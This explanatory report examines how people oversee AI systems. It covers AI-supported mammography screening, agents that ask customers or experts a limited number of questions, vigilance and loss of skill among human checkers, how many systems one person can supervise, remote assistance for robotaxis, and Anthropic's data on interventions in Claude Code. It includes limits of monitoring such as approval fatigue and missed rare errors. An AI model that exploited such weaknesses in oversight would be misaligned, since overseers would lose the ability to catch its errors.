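*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to look at the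 image first and turn on the marks at the end.

A radiologist still read every image, and the AI decided when that radiologist should have a second opinion. The trial therefore tested a way to allocate human attention, not an AI that usually decides alone.

The table combines these results with the final ones, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening detected, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

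| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms among about 53,000 women. This is a much better result than most of the human-AI teams described so far achieved.

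The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer of them, 82 against 93, under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

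Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have shown up within the follow-up period. Some will be dangerous cancers that doctors caught one screening round early, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, which makes early detection a more plausible explanation for many of the additional cancers. Later screening rounds should make it clearer how many were dangerous.

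The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing which images get a second reading from the effect of the scores and marks. Using fewer readers is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the scores and marks probably produced most of the extra detections, and the triage probably produced most of the saving in work. A comparison group with the same number of second readings, assigned to images at random, would have shown how much the choice of images mattered.

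Radiologists also rejected many of the AI's warnings. They were told to recall women in the top 1% or so of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Hernström and colleagues think these rejections were important for keeping false alarms down.

The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the radiologists had moderate to high experience and that the trial didn't evaluate cost-effectiveness. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun using the method. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a trial in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

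A Spanish trial let the AI clear low-risk images without a radiologist, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) covers 31,301 women, whose images all received a standard double reading as well. Compared with standard reading, the AI approach cut radiologists' workload by 64% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but it also raised recalls by 15%, more than the trial's limit allowed. A cancer that the AI cleared but the standard reading found would have counted against the AI. The design therefore avoids much of the selection problem, though it can't count cancers that neither method found.

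A risk score only roughly indicates where a second reader would help, because an obvious tumour gets a 10 even though the first radiologist would have found it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara that MASAI used with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with that score, which radiologists had missed at screening or which hadn't yet appeared, stayed at about 45%. The newer version is better at flagging cancers that radiologists already find, so it may not make second readings much more useful.

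### Whether an answer would change anything

An AI agent that handles a customer's order has to choose what to ask, unlike a screening programme, where the second radiologist always answers the same question. Some of the answers the agent could get would not change what it does.

The *value of information* is how much the agent's expected result would improve if it heard the person's answer before acting, just as looking out of the window can help someone decide whether to take an umbrella. The agent should ask the person when this value is greater than the loss caused by interrupting them.

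Suppose an agent is ordering a shirt, and there is a 70% chance that the customer wants a medium and a 30% chance of a large. Correcting a wrong size means a loss of 10, and interrupting the customer to ask means a loss of 1. Without asking, the agent should order a medium, for an expected loss of 3. A reliable answer would remove that expected loss, so the question is worth 3 and the agent should ask. If the agent were already 95% sure, the question would be worth only 0.5, and it should order without asking. Even a very uncertain agent may have no reason to ask. For example, if it had no idea whether the customer wanted a free gift receipt, it could just include one.

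The value of asking also depends on how accurate the answer is. If customers give their size correctly only 80% of the time, the expected loss after asking is 2, so the question is worth 1 and no longer brings a net gain. The loss from interrupting also varies, for instance when several agents are waiting for the same person.

### Agents with a question budget

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues limited agents to between one and three questions and compared several ways of choosing the questions. They tested eight language models on 382 tasks in retail, airline, telecom and shopping services. Simulated customers began with a vague request and revealed their preferences only when asked.

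Counting questions doesn't distinguish useful ones from pointless ones, so the researchers defined an *attention cost*. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance if the customer has already answered it. Another language model assigned these scores. Two people then compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time.

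The researchers compared unlimited asking with four alternatives:

- *Frugal prompt*: an instruction to ask sparingly and concisely.
- *Value-of-information gate*: the agent asks only if its estimate of how much it would learn about the customer's needs is above a threshold.
- *Hard budget*: the agent can ask at most one, two or three questions.
- *Budget with memory-guided review*: before each question reaches the customer, the same model checks it against a record of the customer's answers and the facts found so far. It can then approve, replace or block the question.

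The table gives averages on scales of 0 to 100, with the two budget rows averaged over limits of one to three.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Judged value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Frugal prompt | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Hard budget | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Budget with review | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

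Only hard limits on the number of questions reduced the demand on the person's attention by much. Agents get most of their total reward without asking anything, so total reward understates how much benefit these limits remove. Of the reward that asking adds, a limit of one question kept 49%, two kept 71% and three kept 80%. The second and third questions added about 22 and 9 percentage points, a steeper decline than for the chess interventions. Beyond three questions, each additional unit of attention added about 1.8 points of reward. A limit of three is better for someone who would give up more than about two points of reward to save a unit of attention, and no limit is better for someone who would give up less.

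The value-of-information gate did poorly even though the theory behind it is sound. In a follow-up with three models, it had the same budget as agents choosing freely and earned 4.6 points less at equal cost. One possible explanation is that it estimated how much the agent would learn, rather than whether the answer would change the agent's action. For example, learning a lot about someone's taste in shirts doesn't help if the shop has only one shirt left. The study didn't test this explanation, and a gate with better estimates might do well.

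Some models were also much better at asking than others. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while the newer GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest reward when no model could ask questions, but it ranked sixth in gain per unit of attention. The best limit was two or three questions for the three most efficient askers and one for the others. A stronger system may need fewer consultations, as Chow's rule implies, but it can also make better use of each one.

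These results depend heavily on the simulated customers. In a smaller test, a limit of one question with review raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the model asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions. On a separate set of research tasks, where the user had up to 20 clues and gave one per question, budgets reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points.

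### Expert answers that an agent can reuse

He, Li and colleagues (2025) used real experts in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*. Their agent, ARIA, checks whether new users of TikTok Pay are the same people as those on a watchlist. They tested it on 11,846 real cases, including 156 true matches, in the order the cases arrived.

ARIA makes a provisional decision and then answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the relevant rules. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If its confidence is moderate or low and budget remains, it asks a compliance expert for the correct answer, an explanation or a rule. It dates and stores the reply for use in later cases, and checks for conflicts with what it stored earlier.

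The table shows results with the language model GPT-4o. The first figure in each pair is the share of true matches found, and the second is the share of non-matches correctly cleared.

| How the agent chose its questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 70.5% / 65.4% | 70.5% / 65.4% |
| At random | 79.5% / 69.9% | 85.9% / 76.7% |
| When confidence was low | 80.1% / 72.2% | 87.2% / 78.5% |
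| ARIA | 83.3% / 74.2% | 89.1% / 80.3% |

Random questions helped a great deal here, unlike random interventions in chess, which did almost nothing. With 1,000 random questions, the agent found 134 matches instead of 110. Those questions covered only about 8% of the cases, so they would have directly corrected about four of the 46 missed matches. Most of the improvement must have come from reusing the experts' answers on other cases, which the weak chess engine couldn't do.

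Choosing the questions well added less. ARIA found 139 matches with 1,000 questions, five more than random asking and three more than asking when confidence was low. It also wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than the low-confidence method. ARIA also stores and retrieves knowledge differently, so these differences aren't purely due to better timing.

He et al. removed parts of ARIA to see which mattered. With 100 questions, removing the self-questioning lost three matches, while limiting the agent to asking for correct answers, without explanations or rules, lost six. The kind of information experts could give therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as when the agent asked for it.

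ARIA's confidence was still unreliable. With no limit on questions, it asked 3,121, and still missed about nine matches and wrongly flagged nearly 1,400 other people. If each question was about a different case, and the expert's reply always led to the right decision, ARIA was wrong in about 16% of the cases in which it was highly confident. By Chow's rule, an agent with that error rate should ask far more often, unless its errors do little harm or the experts' time is very expensive. It isn't obvious that the errors do little harm, since a match usually prevents someone from opening an account.

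In a second test, ARIA correctly identified 63.6% of 13,101 contract clauses with 2,000 questions. Asking when confidence was low gave 57.9%, asking at random 54.9%, and asking no questions 48.7%. A language model stood in for the expert, so the results are weaker evidence of what people can contribute.

### Which triggers work

Stated confidence is more useful for ranking cases than for deciding how many to hand over. A model whose stated confidence is 99% when it should be 90%, and 95% when it should be 70%, still ranks the cases correctly, and only the ranking matters when the number of questions is fixed. This may be why asking when confidence was low worked better than asking at random at every question limit in He and colleagues' tests, even though language models are generally overconfident. Chow's threshold also requires the confidence values to be accurate, so developers should check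 them against past results before using it.

Another option is to have the model answer the same question several times and consult a person if the answers differ. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Five attempts will disagree about 91% of the time, so the system will usually consult a person. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time, five attempts will disagree only about 10% of the time. This method therefore usually misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as KataGo's evaluation of its rings as safe. Comparing two different systems may catch some of these errors. For example, another engine recognised the fortress that Stockfish had misjudged. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared repeated answering with the other triggers.

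The evidence for self-review is mixed. Self-questioning helped modestly in He and colleagues' study. In Zhang and colleagues' study, review without a lasting record of the conversation removed good and bad questions at about the same rate, and slightly lowered reward, by 0.7 points for the same demand on the person's attention. With the record, review removed 20% of the low-value questions and only 5% of the high-value ones. The remaining questions were better by the judge's standards, but reward for the same demand on attention rose by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Review also caused a new mistake in the shopping tasks, where agents sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for the customer's preferences and so didn't ask about them.

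All three triggers respond to the system's uncertainty, and none estimates whether the person would do better. This omission matters because the software agents described earlier did better with a trigger trained on the results of handing over than with one based on the risk of failure. Their helper was another AI, which could repeat a task as often as the researchers needed. Training such a trigger for a human expert would take many more hours of the expert's time, which occasional consultation is meant to save.

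## The limits of human attention

The consultation rules in the previous section treat the person's error rate as fixed, but it can depend on how often they have to intervene. Someone who has watched 500 sound decisions in a row may miss the next bad one or take too long to understand the problem. After a few years of this, they may also have lost the skill to do better than the system.

### Missing rare errors

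During the Second World War, radar operators tended to miss signals late in their shifts. To study this, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran experiments, published in 1948, in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The double steps did not become harder to see, so the likely cause was a drop in *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for a rare event.

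People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long shift. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

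If people check AI decisions in the same way, they will catch 84 of the 100 errors that a system with a 10% error rate makes in 1,000 decisions, and seven of the ten that a system with a 1% error rate makes. The better system still lets fewer errors through (three instead of 16), but the share that the person corrects, *h* in the earlier formula, falls from 84% to 70% only because errors are rarer.

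Consultations partly avoid this problem, but vigilance still matters for errors that the system doesn't flag.

### Taking over without the context

A person who notices a problem or gets a request for help still has to understand the situation. Researchers call this understanding *situation awareness*. In an experiment that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the adviser understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves than those who had worked without it.

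In a driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and about 800 metres in 26, so the median is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need.

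Drivers who take back the wheel from an automated system may not drive well right away. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again.

A human who is slow to take over does little harm if the system can wait safely. A correspondence chess player has days to study a position, and a software agent can usually pause until someone has read its work.

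### Losing skill through disuse

The best-known recent evidence that AI can weaken people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it in only some examinations.

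*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews results from examinations performed without AI before and after an AI system arrived. The detection rate in these examinations was 28.4% in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The comparison covers 795 examinations before and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000.

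The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou is mainly concerned that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference doesn't explain the drop. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

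Healthcare in Europe reports that examinations with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%. That is also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become worse at looking even with AI. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking growths. If people keep searching less when the AI is off, they will miss more growths.

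*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
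|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Their rate was also higher afterwards, but most of that increase disappears when adjusted for differences between patients, so they don't seem to have learned much from it either.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the two results may not conflict, since the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

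*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI over three years at one Japanese centre. But doctors gain experience in that time, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. That study is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but weak evidence of a general or lasting effect.

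All these doctors were still performing whole examinations. Someone who steps in only occasionally gets much less practice and is closer to an airline pilot, who rarely flies by hand. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation reduced. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising instrument failures. These are the skills an intervener needs most. Long-term evidence on human-AI teams in general is scarce. Only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed observed people for more than one episode.

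### When asking less makes each answer worse

A sensible rule for when to consult a person can steadily erode that person's skill. In the earlier example, the confidence threshold for asking fell from 91% to 75% when the person's error rate rose from 4% to 20%. As the system improves, fewer cases fall below 91%, so the person gets less practice and makes more mistakes. The developers notice and correctly lower the threshold, which reduces the person's practice further. Although each change follows the rule, the person may end up unable to help with the cases that need them most.

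The rule is flawed because it includes only a consultation's benefit to the current case and leaves out its value as practice. Suppose 100 hard cases a year need a person, and lack of practice would raise that person's error rate on them from 4% to 20%. Staying in practice then prevents 16 errors a year. If each consultation does as much harm as 0.05 of an error, it is worth adding up to 320 a year for practice alone, provided that they keep the person's error rate at 4%. A limit on interventions that ignores this benefit will be too low.

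### Practice cases, planted errors and manual work

Practice can reduce the number of rare targets that people miss. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported success with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. When people returned to images with few targets and no feedback, they continued to search well. Several other attempts to fix the problem had failed.

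*Planted errors* provide the practice during the work itself. Airport X-ray machines, for example, can add pictures of weapons to images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. The 2005 results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If 1,000 decisions contain ten real errors, adding 100 cases with planted errors raises the share of bad decisions to 10%. The person should then catch about 8.4 of the real errors instead of seven, a gain of only 1.4 for checking 100 extra cases.

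Planting errors also risks causing more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one, not because they become worse at telling targets from other objects. Anything that makes them more willing will also make them flag more sound decisions. If correcting an error does as much good as spoiling a sound decision does harm, spoiling 1.4 more of the 990 sound decisions (0.14%) cancels out the extra 1.4 corrections. Planting errors is therefore most useful when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

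Planted errors also show what share of errors the person catches, which can't be measured from ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The planted errors must look like real ones, and someone has to remove any that the person misses before they do damage.

Periodic manual work has experimental support too. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while they did other tasks. Those who did the automated task by hand for ten minutes partway through caught more of the automation's failures afterwards than those who had only monitored it. But the experiment measured attention within a few sessions, so it doesn't show how much manual work is needed to preserve a skill for years.

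### How many systems one person can handle

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of systems that one person can supervise. Let NT be the *neglect time*, how long a system can run unattended, and IT the *interaction time*, how long the person spends on it each time it needs attention. The usual estimate is

fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a system runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, one person can handle 20/4 + 1 = 6 systems, attending to one while the other five run.

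If a better system could run unattended for 120 minutes and still needed only four minutes of attention each time, one person could handle 31 systems. But a longer run leaves more work to read and understand, which is the takeover problem again. If each interaction now takes 12 minutes, the fan-out is 120/12 + 1 = 11. Making the unattended run six times as long therefore less than doubles the number of systems one person can supervise.

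The formula also assumes perfect timing. Six systems that each need four minutes in every 24 would keep the person constantly busy, with no queue. In practice, several will sometimes need help at once, and at other times none will. In a standard queueing model where the time each system runs alone and the time it needs help vary randomly around the same averages, each system waits an average of 5.7 minutes for help, even though the person is idle 19% of the time. With four systems, the average wait falls to 2.6 minutes. The fan-out is better treated as an upper limit than as a staffing target.

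### Several agents waiting for one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how agents should share one person's attention. Each agent has a separate task and is missing one piece of information. For example, an agent choosing a supplier may not know the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do other work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

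In each period, the person is available with fixed probability *a* and can answer at most one question. Answers and successful searches are always correct. Each delay, search, interruption and answer carries a penalty.

An agent that has finished its other work follows a rule with two thresholds, both based on how many searches have failed. The first tells it when to stop searching and ask. The second tells it when to stop searching while it waits for a reply. After *k* failures, let *q*(*k*) be the probability that the next search succeeds. If the person is unavailable, a waiting agent should search again when

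*q*(*k*)·(η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

Here η is the cost of the person's time to answer, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, and *c* is the cost of a search. The expected wait for the person is 1/*a* periods, so the left side is the expected saving from another search.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that a search finds it half the time if they do. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the next search's chance of success drops to 21%, then 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%. With η = *w* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, a search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3.3%, so a waiting agent should give up after five failures.

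When an agent should ask depends on how much an interruption would burden the person. In this example, the agent should ask immediately if the burden is at most 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8. If the burden is 60, the agent should search six times before asking, one more than an agent already waiting, because finding the answer would still avoid the interruption.

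Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with more independent work can need answers from the person more often. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for an answer, so it may be better off searching first. An agent with other work can ask immediately and do that work while it waits, whereas a search would delay the work. In one example, adding a single unit of independent work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The proof covers a limited range of costs and a search that settles the matter in one attempt. When the researchers allowed repeated searches, more work still increased the expected number of answers the person had to give in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

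This complicates the fan-out estimate, which counts extra independent work only as more unattended time. It also means an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using the person's attention badly.

Which question a person should answer first depends on what else is waiting. In one example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, since the agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for the third task. No fixed priority score for each task can produce both choices.

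Wang and colleagues' coordination method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below the average costs of three simple rules, such as always asking. In a test with real language-model agents and a scripted human, its cost was 11% lower than that of a version that ignored competition for the person's attention, but only when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. The 11% figure is based on ten sets of tasks with widely varying results, though the model's predicted saving was similar, at 9%. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two versions had the same cost.

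Assuming that answers are always correct leaves out the problems described earlier in this section. In the model, a person who switches between 48 tasks answers as well as one who has followed a single task from the start. If frequent switching or long absences made answers worse, the best policy would change.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Large fleets of driverless vehicles already rely on a small number of people, who usually give the vehicles advice instead of driving them. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the trucking company Aurora told a US senator that its remote staff can't steer or brake, and that a truck should pull over safely by itself if it gets no reply. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

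Waymo reported that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an assistant was on duty. It has expanded from six cities to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so these figures may be out of date. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress.

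The staffing ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help. By the fan-out formula, one person can cover 43 cars if each car runs unattended for 42 times as long as it takes to help it. If helping took 20 seconds, every car could request help about once every 14 minutes. The same ratio would also fit a fleet that requested help once a day and had staff to spare. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

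Waymo wrote in its own letter to Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers, much as the agents in Wang and colleagues' model withdraw their questions. Waymo puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", without giving a number. Sending a signal one way typically takes 0.15 seconds from its US centres and 0.25 seconds from those in the Philippines. The assistant therefore probably spends much of the response time looking at the scene and deciding what to do.

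Waymo's assistants wait for requests from the cars instead of watching them continuously. This spares the assistants hours of looking for rare errors, but it means the car must recognise when it needs help. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car fails to do this. For example, two companies' cars have driven into fresh concrete.

A request for help can also go wrong. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but according to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. This single case shows that the car's own checks don't always catch an assistant's mistake, though it can't show how often this happens.

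Companies try to keep their assistants alert and well practiced. Waymo retrains and recertifies its assistants every six months, and its training includes simulations based on recorded events. Tesla's assistants typically work 7.5 active hours per shift, while Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, including breaks. The companies' letters don't include evidence on how well these measures work.

Staffing is hardest when many cars need help at once. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 that made Pony.ai's cars pull over. One remote assistant spent several hours checking cars and calling passengers. Caixin Global (2026) reported that nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. If all 43 cars assigned to one person stopped together and each needed two minutes, the last would wait 84 minutes. Zoox, another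 robotaxi company, makes fewer cars available when its assistants are overloaded. This can keep a gradual rise in requests manageable, but it doesn't help passengers whose cars have already stopped.

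## How often people step in when AI agents write software and do research

Two developers of coding agents have published figures on how often people step in, which robotaxi companies won't disclose for their cars. A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and test the results. It may take dozens of actions between one human message and the next. The figures also show why people step in, but they are weaker evidence of how much the interventions help, because nobody repeated the same jobs without them.

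### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, the agent needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Only full auto-approval, which users can switch on, counts as occasional intervention, because the agent then keeps working unless they interrupt it.

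People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval about 20% of the time. After 750 sessions, they chose it over 40% of the time. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A *turn* begins with a message from the user and ends when the agent stops.

Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little reason to interrupt. With auto-approval on, interrupting is the main way to stop a mistake, so it makes sense that people interrupt more as they approve less. The switch to auto-approval could explain the whole increase in interruptions. If people interrupted 1% of turns when approving actions and 21% when not (rates invented to fit the totals), moving from 20% to 40% auto-approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9% without anyone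 changing their behaviour in either mode.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also watch more actively and know better when to step in. Or they may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The interruption rate is consistent with all of these explanations.

Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight, because an approval given without thought can't improve the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

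People intervene much more often than they interrupt the agent, because many of their ordinary messages also correct it or give it new information. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. At that rate, interrupting 9% of turns means interrupting about nine times per 1,000 actions, but the user also sends a new message after every ten actions or so.

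The agent also starts many of the exchanges. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A sensible rule for when to consult people would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the questions were necessary or well timed.

The first Anthropic study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This can be consistent with the increase in questions and interruptions, because a long task can have more interventions in total but fewer per action. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude made the estimates and sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when none was involved.

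Only 0.8% of the sampled actions, or about one in 125, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing only those would be a good use of a small number of interventions if irreversible mistakes do the most harm and the software can reliably identify the actions that could cause them.

### Supplying information and correcting mistakes

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. The table shows the most common reasons.

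| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
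| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 46% of Claude Code's stops were to request information or access that it didn't have. Asking people to correct its reasoning wasn't among the common reasons, probably because an agent usually doesn't detect its own reasoning mistakes. People have to notice those mistakes themselves, but the figures can't show how often they did because the largest category of interruptions combines corrections with missing context.

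The difference matters because the two kinds of help should change in opposite ways as agents improve. For example, an agent might lack an essential requirement in 20% of tasks, perhaps because nobody told it which customers a program must support. It might also make a serious reasoning error in some share of tasks. Either problem makes a task fail. If the problems are independent, the success rates are as follows:

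| | Weaker agent (errors in 50% of tasks) | Stronger agent (errors in 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | 72% |
| Person supplies every missing requirement | 50% | 90% |
| Person corrects half of the reasoning errors | 60% | 76% |

Correcting errors adds 20 percentage points for the weaker agent and 4 for the stronger one. Supplying requirements adds 10 points for the weaker agent and 18 for the stronger one, because the stronger agent is more likely to succeed once it knows what the person wants. That gain would shrink if better agents could find or guess the requirements without help.

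The question-budget tests described earlier are consistent with this. On the telecom tasks, each question added about 20 points of reward on average for GPT-6-Astra, but only about one point for the older GPT-4.1. The simulated customers had information the agents needed, so the gains came mainly from customers supplying requirements. These figures are averages, so one more question wouldn't necessarily have added another 20 points.

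The evidence on correcting errors is less direct. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, since they would make fewer mistakes for people to correct. The researchers probably counted more than interruptions as interventions, because interrupting 9% of turns in a four-turn session would average only 0.36 interruptions per session.

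These figures don't show how much each intervention helped. The decrease covers all sessions, but the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and nobody knows how the agent would have done without the interventions. Comparing sessions with many and few interventions wouldn't solve this, because people step in more when the work is going badly. Sessions with more interventions could therefore fail more often even if every intervention helped.

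In a controlled test, researchers would give the same agent the same tasks with no help, with a few hints, and with a person working alongside it throughout. They would also need to record the person's time. If a task takes a person three hours, and the person would otherwise do every failed task by hand, a ten-minute intervention would need to raise the agent's chance of success by about six percentage points to save as much time as it takes, on average.

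### How much the person needs to know

Anthropic's later study compared users by their apparent expertise in the task, which Claude rated on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the ratings on how precise users' instructions were, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. An accountant with no programming experience could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules an accounting program had to follow.

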